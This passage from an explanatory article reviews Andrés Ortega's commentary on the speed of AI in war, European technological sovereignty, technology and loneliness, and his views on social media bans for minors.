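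Ortega worries about the speed of AI in war. He argues that even weak AI can make a lethal decision faster than the best soldier or general, especially if the other side has it too. This is probably the strongest argument in the article, and it doesn't depend on his claims about AGI or understanding. If both armies have such weapons, each has a reason to stop waiting for a human to approve the shot. Russia and Ukraine have since used drones that guide themselves over the last stretch when jamming cuts the radio link, although as far as is publicly known, a person usually still picks the target.

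Ortega isn't known to have revised the article. He had changed his view of the timing before he wrote it. In 2019 he told Palacios that robots and AI would be able to make decisions, but that this was still a long way off. Four years later he thought the danger from agents was imminent.

### Independent writer

The Globalist now describes Ortega as an independent writer who publishes regularly in the foreign affairs magazine Política Exterior, Agenda Pública and the online newspaper elDiario.es. When the TELOS article appeared, he was also directing the Observatorio de las Ideas ("Observatory of Ideas"), a publication that tracks new ideas. As with Foreign Policy, the ideas it covers aren't necessarily his own.

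He has also returned to writing books. In 2019 he told Palacios he would like to write science fiction, to deal with things that are difficult to explain, and in 2025 he published *Sé agua* ("Be Water"), a novel about the future. The same year, his essay *Soledad sin solitud* (roughly "Loneliness Without Solitude") won the Jovellanos prize. Alonso (2026), in *El olvidado arte de estar a solas*, describes the essay's opening, which updates Edward Hopper's painting of a late-night bar so that all the customers stare at their screens. Ortega had connected technology with loneliness in the robots book, and near the end of the TELOS article he worried about "digital amnesia", the habit of not remembering what a device can look up.

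Ortega's clearest statement on technological sovereignty is still his 2020 column calling Europe a digital colony. The term means the ability of a state or the EU to make its own decisions about the technologies it depends on. Agenda Pública has since published a good deal on the subject, but not all of it is by Ortega. In July 2026, for example, José Ignacio Torreblanca of the European Council on Foreign Relations, on whose council Ortega sits, argued there that sovereignty means controlling the process, not European self-sufficiency.

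Australia has barred under-16s from the main social media platforms since December 2025, and other governments have considered doing the same. In an article of 18 September 2026, which Agenda Pública's *redes sociales* page summarises, Ortega warned that a ban could push minors into less regulated parts of the internet and force adults to prove their age. He preferred graduated restrictions, holding platforms responsible and trying to build safe online spaces for all adolescents.

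This fits his complaint to Palacios in 2019 that algorithms were starting to offer people desires before they had them, and that no democracy controlled Facebook. He blamed the companies then too, and it makes sense to regulate the product as well as the customer. But his objection about adults also applies to his own proposal. A platform that treats 13-year-olds differently from 16-year-olds has to check every user's age, unless parents set the limits on the child's phone. Safe spaces avoid this problem only if teenagers want to use them.
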